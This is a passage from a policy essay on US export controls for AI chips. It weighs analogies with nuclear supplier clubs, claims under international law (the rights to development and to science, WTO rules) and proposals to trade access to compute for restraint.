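The Nuclear Suppliers Group fits part of the definition of a cartel. Its members compete for orders but have agreed on conditions of sale, so none is supposed to win a contract by requiring weaker safeguards. But they do not fix prices or production, and a member that refuses an export loses the sale. Countries with no reactors to sell also support the controls. In *Article III and preambular paragraphs 4 and 5* (2010), the Vienna Group of Ten urged all NPT parties to ensure that their nuclear exports do not help anyone build weapons. The paper's sponsors included Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which generate no nuclear power and had no obvious profit to protect.

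The chip industry fits the definition of a cartel even less well. The US government ordered Nvidia and its American competitor AMD to limit exports; the companies did not agree between themselves to do so. Nvidia also campaigned for permission to sell more, which cartel members don't usually do. It publicly opposed the 2025 caps, and Phenomenal World (2025) credits personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with persuading President Trump to drop the ban on selling H20 chips to China.

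The caps would not necessarily have raised Nvidia's prices either. Chips that Nvidia could not sell to Brazil would have gone to customers in the United States, who would have faced less competition for them and, if anything, paid less. Favoured buyers would probably have gained from the caps, and Nvidia would probably have earned at least as much without them.

The charge has some force here, because American-owned buyers are exempt from the licence that their local competitors in the five listed countries need. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a company benefits because its competitors' supplies become more expensive or slower to arrive. An American cloud company in Jakarta can benefit in this way without making an agreement with anyone. Microsoft's opposition to the 2025 caps suggests that such companies did not simply write the controls for their own benefit, but we can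 infer little from it about the later exemption.

The *cartel* label also hides how much power one government has. *The Global Compute Cartel*, an essay by the newsletter writer karimalmansour, uses the word only in its title. It describes the United States using its hold on chip designs, software and machinery to influence where others can build large data centres, which is closer to a monopoly than a cartel. The American government also collects a 25 percent tariff on H200s bound for China, much as a monopolist might charge a high price. But a government that mainly wanted revenue would hardly block sales of the more expensive chips to China.

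American officials do include economic advantage among their aims. When the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the United States led in AI and chip design and that it was "critical that we keep it that way", according to Fortune (2025). David Feith, a former White House official, called export controls important for preserving "technological, economic, and national-security advantages" in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). Vipra considers industrial policy legitimate but objects to mixing it with national security. China made a similar accusation when it took the earlier controls to the WTO in December 2022.

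Combining export controls with export promotion adds to this suspicion. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a commentary published by Fudan University in China, describes a "dual-track approach" of tightening access to chips while offering packages of American technology for export. A government can sincerely fear diversion and still choose a remedy that also helps its own companies, as the exemption for American-owned buyers appears to do.

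### How permanent is the hierarchy?

The NPT's hierarchy is close to permanent. Only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 qualify as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty. India first tested one in 1974, and no later conduct could qualify it. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, and Jaswant Singh condemned the extension for legitimising the existing arsenals "in perpetuity".

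No treaty fixes a country's rank for access to AI chips, and several countries have moved up or down since 2025, which disproves the claim that every country's place is fixed. But these changes cause another problem, because companies have to plan data centres under rules that Washington may rewrite. The American position at the top is the part of the hierarchy most likely to last, especially if the United States still aims for the largest possible lead.

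Even that depends on how long other countries need American technology. Vipra argues that refusals encourage countries to develop their own, and cites work in India, China and the European Union on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor follows. India's supercomputers and rockets are encouraging precedents for large countries with many engineers. But a country the size of Laos could not build an advanced chip industry or expect the suppliers to negotiate a special exemption.

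### Is it apartheid?

"Apartheid" is the wrong word for chip controls. Under apartheid, South Africa's government classified its own population by race and used the classification to deny most people the vote, freedom of movement and much of the land. International law treats apartheid as a crime against humanity. A chip licensing system sorts countries and companies without taking away anyone's political rights, and officials can revise the categories or approve an application.

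A critic might reply that the comparison is only about status, that an outside authority ranks people by something they cannot change. The American exemption does have this feature, since it depends on the nationality of a company's parent. But "discrimination by nationality" describes that accurately and leaves open whether the security concern justifies the difference in treatment. Governments routinely discriminate by nationality in trade, sometimes for good reasons. Since nobody can have a good reason for apartheid, using that word settles the question in advance.

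### Is any state owed another's exports?

Suppliers answer all these accusations by saying that a country may decide what to sell. Kumar accepts that states have a generally recognised right to control what leaves their territory. India relied on the same right when it stopped trading with South Africa in 1946 in protest at its racial laws.

Supplier clubs present their rules as an exercise of this right. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026) reproduces a statement by the Zangger Committee, an older group of nuclear exporters, that its understandings have "no status in international law" and are arrangements its members make unilaterally. On this view, the members are only announcing what they will not sell.

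The answer works less well for nuclear goods, because suppliers in the NPT promised in Article IV to take part in the fullest possible exchange. They made no such promise about AI chips. But the answer is also weak for chips made abroad, such as those a Taiwanese factory sells to a Brazilian company. A refusal does more harm when the buyer has nowhere else to go. A customer turned away by one baker can go to another, but if every baker in town refuses, they have decided that the customer will go without bread.

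The suppliers' better defence is that a uniform inspection test can fail. At a seminar that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1999) held in New York, one speaker cited Iraq as proof of the need for stronger export controls. Iraq had belonged to the NPT and accepted safeguards while it secretly worked on a bomb, so it would have passed the test that the non-aligned countries prefer. The speaker also asked why, if the group's procedures were so open and governments recognised the need for them, those governments should not move the whole system into the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency is a UN-linked body that carries out the inspections, and most importing countries belong to it, but the group still makes its own rules more than 25 years after the seminar.

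## Claims from the right to development and the right to science

Suppliers have good legal authority for claiming that they may choose their customers. In 1986 Nicaragua won a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice over, among other things, American support for armed rebels and a trade embargo. The court nevertheless accepted that a state may normally stop trading with another when it sees fit, unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation prevents it. A country contesting an American refusal of AI chips therefore needs to find such an obligation. The most likely sources are the right to development, the right to share in the benefits of science, and the rules of the WTO.

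### The right to development

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) followed more than a decade of demands from developing countries for a fairer world economy. Article 1 makes development an "inalienable human right" of every person and of "all peoples". Article 3 gives states a duty to cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development". Article 4 comes closest to a promise of equipment, because it treats international cooperation as essential for providing developing countries with "appropriate means and facilities". A government could reasonably count the chips in a hospital's data centre among those facilities.

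A supplier can cite the same document to defend withholding chips. According to the preamble, international peace and security are essential to development, and under Article 7 every state should strengthen them. A government that keeps chips away from a weapons laboratory could argue that it is strengthening international security.

The Declaration is not legally binding. According to Subedi's *Declaration on the Right to Development*, an introductory note for the UN by a professor of international law, it also does not clearly specify what obligations follow from the right. The Assembly adopted it by 146 votes to 1, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and Japan, West Germany and the United Kingdom were among those that abstained. When governments repeated the principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, the United States again objected to treating development as a right.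 Its objections matter because repeated declarations and practice can turn a principle into customary law, which binds states without a treaty but usually not those that have objected throughout.

In Africa the right to development is part of a binding regional treaty. In 2010 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had violated that right by evicting the Endorois people from their land to make way for a game reserve. But the Endorois brought their claim against their own government, which is very different from Kenya bringing a claim against the United States.

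The Non-Aligned Movement wants a worldwide treaty on the right to development. Speaking for the movement in November 2024, Cuba told a General Assembly committee that negotiating the existing draft would "doubtless be a complex process" (Global Policy UN Watch, *UNGA Third Committee adopts resolution on Right to Development*, 2024). The committee adopted that year's resolution on the right by 129 votes to 25, with 30 abstentions (Third World Network), compared with 172 to 2 in 2005 (Human Rights Voices, *Voting Record on the Draft Resolution on the Right to Development*, 2005). The prospect of a treaty may explain part of the change, since governments find it easier to endorse an aspiration than an obligation. Even a finished treaty would not bind a supplier that refused to join.

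Not every recent American vote is evidence of a legal position. In December 2025 the United States voted against a long list of human rights and social resolutions. *Long Form Explanation of Position with Respect to All Resolutions* (United States Mission to the United Nations, 2025) presents these votes as a protest against a "performative exercise" rather than as an argument about the causes the resolutions support.

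The United States made a more substantive objection in July 2026, to a UN declaration on cities. One paragraph of the declaration urged governments not to use unilateral trade measures that violate international law and impede development. According to *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the American representative defended sanctions as "a vital, legitimate tool" and also rejected the passages on technology transfer to developing countries.

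Most governments take the other side. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 127 to 14, with 38 abstentions, to call for an end to unilateral economic measures that lack UN authorisation or conflict with international law, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. But the resolution is about coercion of developing countries, and the United States would reply that its chip controls are meant to prevent diversion, not to coerce Brazil.

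### The right to science

The right to science is older than the right to development, and most countries have accepted it in a treaty. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948 with American support, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The Declaration is not itself a treaty. Lawyers regard some of its provisions, such as the ban on torture, as customary law, but few would say the same of Article 27.

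The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966 turned the right to science into treaty law. More than 170 states are parties, and under Article 15 they recognise everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". President Jimmy Carter signed the covenant for the United States in 1977, but the Senate has never approved it. A country that has only signed a treaty should still not act to defeat its purpose, but requiring a licence for chips hardly does that.

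Unlike the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, which restrict exports of chipmaking machines, are bound by the covenant because they have ratified it. China has ratified it too. A Chinese scientist therefore has a better treaty argument against the Dutch controls than a Brazilian scientist has against the American ones, although the security case for restricting China is much stronger. Of the five countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security singled out in November 2026, Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand are parties to the covenant, but Malaysia and Singapore are not, so it would seem odd for those two to accuse others of breaching it.

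The most detailed interpretation of the right to science is *General comment No. 25* (2020), by the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the independent experts who monitor compliance with the covenant. It is a "non-binding treaty body pronouncement" (Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann, *Innovating in uncharted terrain*), so courts and governments can adopt as much of it as they find persuasive.

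The committee interprets the right broadly. It counts "technological instruments" among the benefits of science and includes information technology in applied science. It also holds that people have a right to take part in research, not only to use what others invent. It points out that the French, Spanish and Russian texts of Article 27 have "participate" where the English text has "share".

This wider reading weakens a common defence of the controls, that anyone can still use American models over the internet. A Kenyan doctor who consults such a model benefits from science, but a Kenyan computer scientist who can't get enough chips to train or modify one is shut out of part of the research. The committee also warns that telling poor countries to concentrate on applied science widens the gap in knowledge and power between states.

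The committee expects AI to bring large productivity gains and calls for global regulation, because fragmented national responses would perpetuate "technological divides". It does not discuss chips or export licences.

### From a person's right to another state's duty

An AI chip is clearly a benefit of science, but it is harder to show who has a right to claim one and who would have to provide it.

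The covenant's right belongs to "everyone", which includes patients and researchers but not cloud companies or governments. The 1986 Declaration adds "peoples", and Subedi thinks states might also count as holders, since Article 2 gives them a right to make their own development policies. In any case, a government can make a claim on behalf of its population, but it must then show that the chips would benefit that population. A health ministry that wants 500 H100s to read scans could plausibly argue this, unlike a security ministry that wants them to track journalists.

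Most human rights duties fall on a person's own government. The preamble to the 1986 Declaration gives each people's own state the primary responsibility for creating conditions favourable to development. If a country has no reliable electricity for a data centre, its citizens' first complaint is against their own government.

The covenant provides some basis for duties across borders. Each party promises to take steps "individually and through international assistance and co-operation", and unlike the equivalent promise in the companion covenant on civil and political rights, this one isn't limited to people in the party's territory. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights concludes that states have obligations abroad, including to make multinational companies they control respect the right to science wherever those companies operate. If that is correct, it would be strange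 if a government had a duty to stop a company from violating people's right to science abroad but could order the company to violate it.

Several wealthy parties have rejected part of this reading, calling assistance to other countries a moral rather than a legal duty. The United States is not a party, but it is bound by Articles 55 and 56 of the UN Charter, in which members pledge to act together for economic and social progress. That pledge is too general to decide a licence application.

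### A duty to supply

The most ambitious claim is that countries with chips must provide them to countries that lack them. The committee wants developed states to contribute to science in developing countries and compares access to research products with access to essential medicines. It also counts access to applications of science "critical to the enjoyment of the right to health" among the covenant's core obligations.

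If a small number of chips would let a hospital detect tuberculosis that it now misses, withholding them is rather like withholding a drug. The comparison is hard to extend to a cluster of 50,000 H100s. A dose of medicine treats an identifiable patient who may have no alternative, whereas a country without its own cluster can often rent computing time or use older chips. These substitutes are worse, and another government may be able to cut them off, but they make it hard to argue that each large cluster is critical to anyone's health.

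It would also be hard to say who had broken the duty. If Malawi has no chips, the texts provide no way to divide responsibility among the several countries that help to make them, and set no quantity or price for the chips. The committee wants countries to share benefits "with due incentives and regulations", so companies could still charge for their products.

A rich country may still have good moral reasons to give a poor one computing time. But turning those reasons into a legal claim on chips would require a new agreement that specifies who provides how much, and under what conditions. Without one, the claim comes close to the "duty dumping" that Buchanan and Keohane warn against.

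### A duty not to obstruct

A Brazilian hospital with money and a willing seller asks much less of the United States, only that it not block the sale. This claim applies particularly well to the foreign direct product rule, because the chips may never enter American territory.

The committee supports a duty of this kind. It asks parties to remove laws that "unjustifiably limit" access to scientific goods and services, and to avoid restricting the movement of goods and knowledge more than Article 4 of the covenant permits. It also presumes that backward steps are unlawful, including policy changes that reduce international scientific collaboration. Until November 2026 a Brazilian university could buy advanced chips without a licence. The new licence requirement could fall under that presumption if it disrupts the university's work with foreign laboratories.

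The duty is conditional, though, and a lot depends on the conditions. As the committee interprets Article 4, a restriction has to meet these standards:

- It has a basis in law and serves the general welfare in a democratic society.
- It is compatible with the nature of the right and leaves the right's core intact.
- No less restrictive measure could reasonably achieve the same aim.
- Its burdens do not outweigh its benefits.

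This test does not bind the United States, but it is useful for examining the licence requirement for Brazil. The requirement is in a published regulation, and preventing diversion is a legitimate aim. But narrower measures are available, such as restricting only the planned TikTok data centre or approving well-guarded sites in advance. Whether the burdens outweigh the benefits depends on how many applications the Bureau refuses and how long the others take, which nobody can know a few weeks after the rule took effect.

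If Sullivan is right about the link between China's civilian and military sectors, a narrower control might not work there, so a broad refusal could pass a test that the Brazilian requirement fails.

The committee also says that, as a precaution, governments may act before the science is certain if the possible harm threatens human life. A supplier could therefore argue that it need not wait until someone has used AI to build a pathogen before denying compute. However, when the risks are controversial, the committee wants governments to make them public so that people can debate whether to accept them.

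### Does sovereign equality help?

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. In the Völkerrechtsblog essay on chip controls, the law student Shivam Kumar also argues that a ranking made in Washington undermines this equality and each country's entitlement to chart its own economic future. As a result, he concludes, an executive order can effectively cancel the right to development. Kumar argues for changing the law more than he describes what courts have decided.

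The argument from sovereign equality is too broad to support a claim to equal access to compute. States have equal legal status, but they constantly treat one another differently through trade agreements, visas, aid and alliances. If sovereign equality forbade that, customs unions would be illegal. The UN Charter itself gives five countries a veto in the Security Council.

Sovereign equality supports a narrower objection about jurisdiction. One state normally has no authority to govern conduct in another, so a Taiwanese manufacturer could ask why it needs American permission to sell to Brazil. The United States would answer that the manufacturer uses American technology and accepted the conditions attached to it. Lawyers disagree about how far such conditions can continue to apply to a product. But Taiwan's government, rather than Brazil's, has the clearest right to complain about rules for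 Taiwanese manufacturers. Even if the objection succeeded, the United States could refuse to license sales from its own territory.

Kumar also writes that a country in the AI Diffusion Rule's middle tier had no international forum in which to contest its classification. This is slightly too strong, because a member of the WTO can bring a complaint there, and WTO law, unlike the covenant, binds the United States.

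### The WTO's ban and its security exception

The WTO's rules on goods are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article XI:1 prohibits restrictions on exports other than duties, taxes and charges, and it expressly covers export licences. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had breached the article with semiconductor licensing practices that delayed exports by up to three months. Article I:1 requires members to extend any trading advantage they give one country to all other members. On the face of it, a member that requires a licence to export AI chips to Brazil but not to Poland breaches both articles.

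The United States would rely on Article XXI, the security exception, which allows a member to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials, concern arms and other goods traded "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment, or be taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

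In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel rejected the American view that a government alone decides whether it meets these conditions. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Central Asia. The panel ruled that it could decide for itself whether there was an emergency, which it described as armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability. A government could largely define its own security interests, but it had to do so in good faith and explain them well enough for a panel to assess them. The measure also had to be a plausible way of protecting those interests. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly connected to it.

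Chip controls on China would raise a closer question. In December 2022 another panel held that American tensions with China over Hong Kong were not grave enough to count as an emergency. But that dispute was about labels on imported goods, and a panel might view chips that can help design weapons differently. The United States could also rely on the clause about supplying a military establishment, which fits a shipment to a Chinese military laboratory much better than one to a hospital.

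The United States could not plausibly claim an emergency in its relations with Brazil. It would have to argue that the emergency is with China and that Brazil is a route for diversion. A panel applying the 2019 reasoning would probably ask for some connection between Brazil and the danger, and the Bureau has published no evidence of one.

No panel has heard any of these arguments about AI chips. On 12 December 2022, China asked for consultations, the first stage of a WTO dispute. Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade* that China accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security. The US Trade Representative (USTR) lists the case as pending in *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, which shows nothing later than February 2023. That month, the United States answered a request to join the consultations from Taiwan, which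 had cited its industry's 26 percent share of global semiconductor revenue. In its reply, USTR restated the US position that national security is not open to WTO review.

China could have requested a panel after 60 days but may have seen little to gain. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped functioning in 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, as the United States did after it lost the Hong Kong case. China also restricts exports of rare earths and other minerals on security grounds, so a ruling that narrowed Article XXI could later work against it.

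### A duty to give reasons

The easiest claim for an excluded state to defend is a more modest one, that a supplier may refuse but must explain the refusal and let an independent party review it. The supplier would identify the danger, describe the evidence in general terms, and tell the state what it could change.

A requirement to give reasons for a restriction does not depend on whether the right to science creates duties abroad, or on how many chips a country such as Malawi is owed. A supplier could accept the requirement and still refuse every Chinese application. The other legal standards presuppose it, because no one can judge whether a restriction is proportionate, or plausibly connected to an emergency, without knowing why it was imposed.

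Some of the support comes from law that binds the United States. GATT Article X, which China also invoked, requires members to publish their trade rules and administer them impartially. It also calls for independent review of decisions on customs matters, though the United States could argue that export licensing on security grounds is not a customs matter. American policy contains a similar standard. Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points* cites a 2024 Senate subcommittee report which found that the Bureau is largely free to run export controls as it sees fit, provided it does so "transparently and predictably". None of this gives Brazil an enforceable right to an explanation, but the United States would struggle to call the demand unreasonable.

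The need for secrecy is a more serious objection. Some evidence of diversion comes from informants or intercepted messages, and GATT Article XXI allows a government to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. But this is a better reason to withhold details than to say nothing. The Bureau could disclose how many suspicious shipments it has traced through a country, or which part of that country's customs procedure worries it, without revealing how it found out.

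A state can also give reasons that explain very little. In the 2019 case, Russia described its security interests so vaguely that the panel found the description only minimally satisfactory, yet Russia still won. A duty to give reasons therefore achieves little unless a reviewer can reject bad ones. The Bureau's internal appeals are no substitute for such a reviewer, and Steinfeld notes that American courts generally defer to the government on national security.

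An international reviewer is unlikely soon. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with the United States and the European Union both objecting (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). A domestic reviewer would be more practical. Congress could let judges with security clearance hear appeals from foreign buyers and governments, and send a decision back if the evidence did not support it. Brazil might still lose such an appeal, but if the judges found that the Bureau's evidence concerned only the data centre at Pecém, they could ask why a hospital in São Paulo needs a licence.

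## Proposals to trade compute access for restraint

An independent reviewer could make the United States explain why Brazilian buyers need a licence, but Brazil might still not get the chips. Some proposals therefore go further and treat a club of suppliers as acceptable only if it gives excluded states something dependable in return. A state might promise to prevent diversion, open its data centres to inspectors and stay out of frontier training, and the suppliers would promise it money, chips, computing time or the use of AI models.

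One argument for trading compute access for restraint is that if controls protect everyone, it is unfair for the countries that lose the most civilian computing to bear most of the burden. Another is that a government that consented to a deal in negotiations has a reason to keep it even when it could evade the rules. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish this kind of support from mere compliance. Both arguments hold only if the promised compute is dependable. A supplier can already sell or donate chips when it likes, but under a bargain the other side can claim them, and can stop keeping its own promises if they don't arrive.

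### What a supplier could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts what rich states and companies could share into three groups: resources for building AI (chips, data, skilled people and training methods), access to finished models, and money.

Several governments could buy compute jointly and admit users by agreed criteria, much as European states share particle accelerators at CERN. Governments, charities or cloud companies could also pay part of a developer's computing bill. Companies could charge less for finished models in poor countries. In January 2025, a year of OpenAI's standard paid subscription cost $240, at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. Regional prices are hard to maintain, though, because customers in rich countries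 can hide their location.

Governments could tax AI profits and add the revenue to their aid budgets. Under another proposal, the Windfall Clause, companies would commit in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally.

These benefits differ in how valuable they are to the recipient, how easily someone could misuse them, and how easily the supplier could withdraw them.

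| Benefit | Value to the recipient | Risk of misuse | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High for a country with power, engineers and data; the owner can train and adapt models | Highest, since the owner can divert them or train in secret | Hard after delivery, but the supplier can refuse replacements |
| Hosted compute | Nearly as high, with no data centre to build | Moderate, since the host can watch for suspicious jobs | Immediate |
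| Model access | Useful at once, but with little say over how the model works | Lower through a monitored service, higher for a downloadable model | Immediate for a service, impossible for a downloaded model |
| Cash | Useful for any purpose, including clinics and power lines | Lowest | Easy to stop, hard to recover |

The last two columns mostly conflict. A supplier can be more generous with a service that it can monitor and cut off, but such a service is the least dependable option for the recipient. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, so a hospital can rely on keeping it, but so can a criminal. Cash largely avoids this problem and lets recipients choose what they need, but it buys chips only if the supplier allows the sale. Brazilian companies already have money and need a licence, so cash would not address their complaint.

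Dennis and colleagues don't recommend one package for everyone. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, combines several of these benefits. The framework would redistribute economic gains and transfer technology and skills to "Global Majority" countries, roughly the developing world, while preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It makes restraint part of the scheme from the start and sets out what recipient states need before they are ready to take part. Much would depend on who judges readiness, because a supplier with that power could refuse any recipient by calling it unready.

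### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes giving countries access to chips in return for accepting safety rules. An International AI Agency would set standards for frontier training, check that countries apply them, and promote AI research and access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has similar duties for nuclear power. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, exporting states would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. Belfield takes this rule from Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which makes international safeguards a condition of nuclear exports.

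Under Belfield's proposal, a compliant country would be allowed to buy chips at its own expense. To qualify, it would have to track its chips and have domestic rules for frontier AI that met the agency's standards. The agency would judge compliance. The scheme needs the active participation of only the governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield also wants the agency to help countries build skills and computing infrastructure, though he describes this help only in outline.

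Belfield would start with a registry of the most advanced chips, which could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Next, each chip's successive owners would be recorded, so that the last one would have to answer for a missing chip. Security features inside the chips would follow. Exporters would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the final stage. Belfield thinks the threat of withholding chips would keep working because they go out of date within a few years, so no country could stockpile them and then leave the agency.

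For Brazil this would be a clear improvement on the present rules, because it would face a published test that it could pass by its own conduct. Non-aligned countries have long wanted such a test for nuclear trade. Malawi would gain much less, because it can't afford the chips it would be allowed to buy, and the agreement compensates countries only for being refused.

Belfield raises several objections to his own proposal. Critics could call the agreement a new NPT that divides the world into two classes. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it, and the agreement would give more people a reason to smuggle. It could also antagonise China, though Belfield replies that American controls already shut China out and his agreement would give it a way to regain access. That answer was reasonable in 2024, but since January 2026 Chinese buyers have been able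 to apply for H200s without their government joining any safety regime, so Beijing would have less to gain from signing.

### Access under a ban on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more drastic trade. Its authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it. Their draft would ban, possibly for decades, training runs above a fixed size and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, but countries that joined could keep running existing models and buying chips.

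Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, though its owner could keep it. A technical body would track every chip sale, by default approving sales between members and denying sales to everyone else. Members would have no right to models trained by others unless the owner agreed. A member with no AI industry could therefore buy chips and run any models their owners sold or published, but no one would be obliged to supply it with chips or models.

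The United States and China would make the main decisions. They would start as the only members of an Executive Council, each with a veto, and the council's members would fund the regular budget. They could amend the agreement between themselves, while other parties could only recommend amendments. If inspectors couldn't verify how a country was using its chips, the council might be able to disable them remotely. It could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips, allowing for replacements and modest growth. Such a cap would suit countries that already have plenty of chips, and the article creating it reserves no share for countries with few.

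An earlier version gave other governments more say. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives each party one vote in a conference that sets policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the council's 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats. All parties pay on a scale derived from the UN's, and they can make voluntary contributions for purposes that include helping members put safe AI to good use. Under the later draft, most countries pay nothing towards the regular budget and have no vote.

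Unlike current American policy, both drafts would require the leading powers to stop as well. An excluded state that fears an AI accident in California might value this more than access to chips. But staying out would be dangerous, because members could sabotage facilities, or attack them as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence there. A government that signed under that threat might comply without accepting the rule as legitimate.

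### One percent of a year's chips

A French national commission has proposed a "1% AI" mechanism to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries, as Belfield reports. Suppose that chip makers instead pledged 1 percent of a year's output to a common pool. IFP's forecast for American vendors in 2025 was about 11 million chips. One percent of that is

11,000,000 × 0.01 = 110,000 chips.

The pool would cost about $3.4 billion, based on the price of roughly $31,000 per H100 that Scher and colleagues give. It would draw about 154 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per installed chip. These figures treat every chip as an H100, although newer chips are more powerful and cost more.

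Dennis and colleagues leave open whether states should get equal shares, whether shares should follow population, or whether the poorest should get more. The choice matters a great deal because the poorest countries have a small fraction of the world's people. Suppose the United States and China take nothing, because they already have far more compute than anyone else. The other 191 UN members have about 6.5 billion people, of whom about 700 million live in countries that the World Bank classes as low-income, one rough measure of need.

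| Country | Equal share per state | Equal share per person | Low-income countries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 580 | 24,500 | 0 |
| Brazil | 580 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Kenya | 580 | 960 | 0 |
| Malawi | 580 | 370 | 3,500 |
| Estonia | 580 | 23 | 0 |

If the pool divided its chips by population, India would receive about half as many in one year as the AI Diffusion Rule would have let it buy in three. Brazil would receive 3,600 chips, which could run many hospital and government services. Equal shares per state would instead give Estonia over a thousand times as many chips per person as India.

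The third rule sends the chips to the poorest countries, but those may not be the countries that can use them best. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 percent of people were online in 2023. A cluster also needs steady power, data and engineers. Kenya has more of these than Malawi but would get nothing under this rule. Malawi's 3,500 chips would cost about $110 million, and its government might reasonably prefer the money. It would be sensible to let countries take their share of the pool as computing time or cash.

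The risk also depends on whether the pool keeps its chips at one site or spreads them across countries. A single site with 110,000 chips would be large enough for frontier training, whereas 370 chips in Malawi would be far too few. A shared site would be cheaper to run and easier to inspect, but its host could shut everyone else out.

### What governments have offered

Actual offers have mostly been aid. Recipients promise no restraint and gain no right to complain if the money stops. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2023 commitment of £80 million (about $100 million) by the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners for AI-driven development in Africa. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million for skills and wider access to AI in developing countries. That sum would buy about 3,200 H100s at $31,000 each, leaving nothing for electricity or staff.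 Loans have been smaller. From January 2020 to September 2023, the American export lender authorised less than $8 million to help low- and middle-income countries buy American AI technology.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. His target was $3 billion, close to the cost of the chips in the one-percent pool. Governments and companies would have to supply the money. The summit also produced a charter on spreading access to AI, but it is voluntary, so an excluded state can't use it to claim chips.

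In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang said China was willing to share its experience and products, especially with developing countries, but he did not specify an amount of money or a number of chips. China could probably share models and training more easily than hardware, since its chip makers could not yet meet demand at home.

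The American agreement with Qatar is closer to a real trade, since Qatar gets chips in return for secure, monitored sites. But Qatar is rich and bargained alone. Poorer buyers are guaranteed nothing under the American AI Exports Program.

### Will the suppliers keep their promises?

An excluded state risks giving something up first and later losing the promised benefits. A country that abandons its own AI programme loses its engineers, and a supplier that no longer fears competition has less reason to keep providing them. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around such benefits could end up more vulnerable than before. The legal article *Treaty-Following AI* lists enforcing benefit-sharing promises over time among the hurdles to agreements on advanced AI.

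The record of similar promises is poor. Rich countries have long had a UN target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but only five of the 31 that Dennis and colleagues counted exceeded it in 2023. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but it has since dropped the cap. AI could make such promises even less reliable, because a state with a decisive lead might be able to break them without fear of punishment.

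*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents that refuse any instruction that would break a chosen treaty. Such an agent in a licensing office might decline to block a shipment that the treaty guaranteed, but officials could switch it off and deny the licence themselves.

Simpler protections seem more useful. The two sides could exchange chips for concessions in small steps, with each shipment arriving before the next concession. Suppliers could put several years of funding into an account they don't control. A fund that already owned shares in AI companies would be harder to defund than an aid budget that a parliament votes on every year.

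An excluded state may protect itself best by offering restraint that the supplier keeps needing. A country that closes its only frontier laboratory has little left to withhold. But the United States needs customs checks against chip diversion every year, and Brazil could suspend its checks if the chips stopped coming. Brazil therefore has more lasting leverage as a possible smuggling route than as a possible rival. However, this rewards countries through which chips might be smuggled and gives Malawi hardly any leverage.

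### Would sharing spread dangerous abilities?

If more countries own chips, someone could misuse them in more places. The risk depends mainly on the number of chips and how they are supervised. A few hundred chips can't train a frontier model, and the operator of a shared data centre can look for signs of a prohibited job without reading the customer's data.

A quantity that is safe today may not stay safe, however. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 30,000 chips now would take about 370 in four years:

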